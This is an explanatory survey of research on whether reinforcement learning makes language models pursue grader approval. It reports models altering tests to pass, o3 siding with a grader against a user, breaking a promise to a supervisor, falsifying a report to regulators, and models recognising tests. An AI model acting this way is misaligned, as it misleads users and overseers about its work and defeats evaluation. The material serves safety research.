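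A gap like this between checkable and open-ended tasks could arise because much of what outcome rewards teach stays within checkable subjects. It could also arise because developers simply trained more on those subjects, or because open-ended tasks need knowledge that people rarely write down. Mathematics training clearly improved conversation in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, so training can transfer, though perhaps too weakly to keep up with direct training.

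### New mathematics from frontier models

In 2026, the most capable AI models produced mathematical results that no person had found before. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) mentions new results from an OpenAI system that came with independently checkable proofs. A model can't recall the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, and guessing a full proof is very hard. These results show that AI systems can solve new and difficult problems, so the failures of a 7-billion-parameter model on OMEGA don't show a limit of language models in general. But a new proof may be a new combination of known methods, and because proofs can be checked, these results are weak evidence of how well models do open-ended work.

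It is much harder to say which part of the training produced this ability. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis of the AI industry, Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute major recent gains to more computing power for reinforcement learning, but also note that companies continue to improve pretraining. Reinforcement learning at these companies can include reward models and scores for intermediate steps as well as checks of the final answer. The pretraining data may contain more proofs than before, and fine-tuning may use solutions from earlier models. A system can also attempt a problem many times and check its attempts before presenting a result.

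Companies don't publish the full mixture, so outside researchers can't separate these causes. To do that, they would need to test the model from just before reinforcement learning on the same problems, with the same tools and number of attempts. If that earlier model also found the proofs, outcome rewards would have made finding them easier or more reliable, but wouldn't have made it possible.

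## Can a model learn to work for the grader instead of the task?

A model can learn a strategy that transfers to many subjects but isn't the one its developers wanted. Checking its work helps a model score well on almost any problem, and so does working out what the grader (whatever scores the model's output) will accept. GRPO strengthens any behavior that is more common in successful rollouts than in failed ones, whether it helped solve the problem or only helped predict what the grader would accept.

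Suppose a grader tests a sorting function on three lists. A function that sorts any list earns a reward of 1, and so does one that handles only those three. A model could learn to write the second function as a shortcut for this task. It could also learn to begin every task by considering what the grader is likely to check, a strategy it can reuse on tasks it has never seen.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

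Reward hacking means earning reward through actions the designers didn't intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn reward and acting on the conclusion. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives examples to show that either can occur without the other:

| | Reward hacking | No reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward-seeking** | A model fakes its test results because it concludes that this will score higher | A model considers faking its test results but expects a grader to catch it |
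| **No reward-seeking** | A boat in a racing game spins in place to collect points | A model solves a programming task without considering its score |

The boat's network does not represent a grader, so its exploit is specific to one game. The model that predicts its exploits will be detected behaves as its developers intended, so counting exploits would not identify it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

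Some models write openly about their graders. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained data showing that a grader would reward an even one. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model disregarded the user and followed the grader. On a set of tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts, but their final actions targeted the grader in 39–42%, so someone who checked the transcripts only for mentions of graders would miss some cases.

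Another problem with stating the grader's preference in the prompt is that a model may recognise the test. In one case, GPT-5.5 recognised it and submitted code in the style that users preferred. A model seeking a good score on the test would have reason to do the same.

### Teaching two copies opposite facts

To avoid this problem, Højmark and colleagues taught models about graders by fine-tuning them on generated documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks, that treated an invented fact as true. One copy of a model trained on documents in which OpenAI's grader favoured list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while OpenAI's leadership favoured ordinary loops. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, none of which described how AI models behave, so the copies had no examples of AI behaviour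 to imitate.

An earlier version of the method taught only one party's preference, and it failed. In one case, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, and used comprehensions. A belief about the law changed its behavior even though it hadn't been trained to follow the law. Giving two parties opposite preferences makes such inferences less of a problem.

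Let R be the share of responses that use comprehensions. The measure is

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, leadership wants loops) − R(grader wants loops, leadership wants comprehensions)

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is +50 percentage points, which means the model follows the grader. A negative gap means it follows the leadership. Percentages can't move far when they start near 0% or 100%, so the researchers usually convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting.

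Højmark and colleagues validated the method on three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which they had fine-tuned to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader over users on average. They attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. If they are right, a change in the gap during training is more informative than its size at one checkpoint. A flaw in the documents, such as one party sounding more believable, would also affect every checkpoint, so it is less likely to explain a change.

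### What changed during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented European regulations. With three features of coding style, six pairs of parties and two directions, they needed 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint.

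The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. Pairs without the grader changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to anything in the documents. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise, but smaller and less consistent on ethical dilemmas and on a standard set of programming exercises.

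A preference about lists is harmless, so the researchers also used documents about honesty. In the promise task, the model needs a restricted tool to finish its work, but it can obtain the necessary rights only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often it made the promise and then broke it, in about 300 attempts per condition:

| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
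|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap in percentage points | 16 | 78 |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.7 | 4.2 |

Swapping the two preferences changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint showed a similarly large gap in a second test, where the model could complete its task only by falsifying a report to regulators.

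The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so these figures don't mean that the documents taught it to lie. Its rate changed much only when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its previous level, whichever party they said wanted honesty. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general.

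Højmark and colleagues found that none of the other explanations they considered adequately accounted for the trend. These included later checkpoints absorbing documents better, or recalling more because they reason for longer. But the trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short.

### Models that had learned to cheat

An experiment with models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, gives more direct evidence on whether models learn a strategy or a narrow pattern. Redwood had used RLVR to train gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks where any solution counted as correct if it passed the tests. Both models learned to alter the tests instead of solving the tasks.

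If the models had learned only to alter tests, they should not have become more likely to build lists the way a grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues gave them the same documents as before, which never mentioned altering tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader's preferred method was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi, the gap was 2 points before the training and 15 after it. The documents may have had less effect on Kimi because they were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, but Redwood had also noticed that Kimi picked up reward-seeking more slowly.

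Outcome rewards had therefore strengthened a tendency that affected choices unrelated to the exploit. This tendency is closer to a reusable strategy than to a shortcut, although it helps the model raise its score rather than do the task. It probably wasn't new, since gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before Redwood trained it. The tests covered only programming, so they don't show whether the tendency would carry over to a conversation or a mathematical proof.

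### A replication that found no effect

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt, made during the ARENA training course, to reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear.

One possible reason is that the training run was too short to produce reward-seeking. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only in about three extra weeks of RLVR. In the version with more training, statements that it was being tested were roughly twice as common. Recognising a test is different from working for the grader, but the comparison suggests that some effects of RLVR on Olmo take a long time to build up.

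The two studies also used models with different training before RLVR. Supervised fine-tuning had made Olmo mention tests more often, and training on preferences between answers had then nearly eliminated the habit. Preference training could have suppressed reward-seeking in the same way. The tasks may matter too, since a model gains little from anticipating a grader that accepts only good solutions.

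The method could also be responsible. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up. vigji fine-tuned Olmo with adapters, which are small sets of added weights, whereas the o3 experiment updated the whole network. This difference alone is unlikely to explain the result, because adapters were enough to reveal large gaps in gpt-oss-120b.

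As a control to help settle the matter, researchers could deliberately train a copy of Olmo to please its grader and then give it the same documents. If the gap stayed near zero, the method would have failed to detect reward seeking. If the gap rose, the original null result would be good evidence that RLVR had not made Olmo seek reward.

Meinke writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. The Olmo result is a reason to doubt that RLVR always makes models reward-seeking, even if it did in o3.

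### When cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat might also start to misbehave where no grader rewards it. Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The models practised programming tasks from the company's own training environments, and some found ways to earn the reward without doing the work. UK AISI's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* summarises Anthropic's main finding, which was that the models that found these exploits then misbehaved on unrelated tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the models to misbehave in those ways.

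The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, rebuilt the experiment outside Anthropic and released its code. It reproduced two versions, one that used prompts and one that fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents. The institute also found some emergent misalignment.

According to Højmark and colleagues, the models learn to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly. On their account, each successful exploit also reinforces a more general willingness to act against what the developers want. This would explain why the models misbehave on unrelated tests, which reward-seeking alone doesn't obviously explain, since misbehaving there need not earn any reward.

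A technique called inoculation prompting provides some support for this account. During training, the prompt tells the model to misbehave, so the same exploit earns the same reward but now follows instructions. Højmark and colleagues report that this partly prevents the misbehavior from spreading, although models can still generalize in unwanted ways.

What transfers seems to depend partly on what the model was asked to do when it earned the reward. If it had learned only to repeat a sequence of actions, it shouldn't matter how the prompt described them. The same could apply to useful strategies. A model rewarded for checking its work might learn to check if it did so unprompted, but if the prompt demanded the check, it might instead learn to follow prompts of that kind.

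### Several goals fit the same behavior

A model that sides with its grader might be pursuing approval as an end in itself, or to keep developers from modifying some other goal it has. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model might pursue reinforcement for each separate action instead of a high score on the whole attempt, or it might pursue deployment regardless of its score. These goals would be about as successful in training as reward-seeking, but they could lead to different behavior later. For example, if a model learned that developers would deploy whichever version scored lower on a certain test, it would aim for a low score if it pursued deployment but still aim for a high one if it pursued reward.

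The model may also have no lasting goal. It could have learned to recall information about the grader and adjust its answer to fit, much as Lee and colleagues' Countdown model compared each result with the target. This habit would be enough to produce the gaps in o3. The experiments show that the model's beliefs about the grader affect its behavior, but not that reward is its goal.

### Why a general habit might beat many tricks

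A trick tied to one task is often easier to find than a general habit of anticipating graders. The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to show how the general habit could still become more common than the trick. The more varied the training tasks are, the rarer the habit can be at the start and still come to dominate. The boundary between the habit dominating and the trick dominating is almost a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

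A simpler calculation gives a similar result. Suppose every kind of task has its own trick, which occurs in 1% of rollouts, while reasoning about the grader occurs in 0.01% and works equally well. With one kind of task, the trick gets 100 times as much reinforcement early in training, because it occurs 100 times as often. With 1,000 kinds of task, each trick is reinforced only on its own task, but reasoning about the grader can be reinforced on all of them. Its total reinforcement is then proportional to 1,000 × 0.01% = 10%, ten times that of any single trick. If reasoning about the grader started out ten times rarer, it would need ten times as many kinds of task to have the same lead.

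This works only if the model applies what it learns on one task to the others. A comment on *Physics of RL* also emphasises this condition. If only a tenth of each update carried over, the general habit in the example would only match the tricks. The same arithmetic applies to self-checking or any other reusable strategy. Varied training tasks could therefore favour both general methods of solving problems and general methods of pleasing graders.

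### Trait Selection Decomposition

In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The framework measures the training pressures that change how often a trait occurs during reinforcement learning. A trait is any property that a model's responses may have, such as lying or checking an answer. The framework breaks down the overall change in the trait's frequency into the pressures that cause it. The researchers verified it empirically in different training pipelines and models. They aim to find out which pressures make unwanted traits more common, so that developers can address the cause.

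The following calculation is a simplified illustration of that aim and not the framework's own formula. Let p be the share of rollouts that have a trait, r₁ their average reward, and r₀ the average reward of the rest. If training makes each rollout more likely in proportion to its reward, then

change in p = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀) / r̄

where r̄ is the average reward of all rollouts. The trait spreads if it raises the reward, and it spreads fastest when it is neither very rare nor nearly universal.

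Suppose the trait is writing code that handles only the tested cases, and 10% of rollouts have it. Half of the training tasks have weak tests, and the other half have thorough ones:

| | Weak tests | Thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward with the trait (r₁) | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Average reward without it (r₀) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average reward overall (r̄) | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Change in the trait's share | +10.0 points | −2.3 points |

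If the trait's share must be the same on both kinds of task, it rises by the average of the two changes, or about 3.8 points. A developer who saw only the total might conclude that reinforcement learning encourages cheating. Splitting the total by kind of task shows that the weak tests cause the increase. In this example, the trait would stop spreading if weak tests made up less than about 19% of the tasks, so the developer wouldn't have to fix every weak test.

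Differences in reward don't explain every change. A coin-flip reward makes r₁ and r₀ equal on average, so the formula predicts no change, but training Qwen on such rewards made it write Python far more often. A full explanation of how traits spread must also include effects of the training algorithm, such as GRPO's cap on updates.

The calculation also assumes that the model can't distinguish weak tests from thorough ones. If it can, the trait could spread on tasks with weak tests and decline on the others. The model would then cheat only where cheating is rewarded, so its behavior would depend on the grader. Anthropic found signs of this in Claude Fable 5, according to Højmark and colleagues. Probes showed that the model represented training environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, increasingly so as training went on. When the researchers steered the model's activations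 against its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it received less reward.
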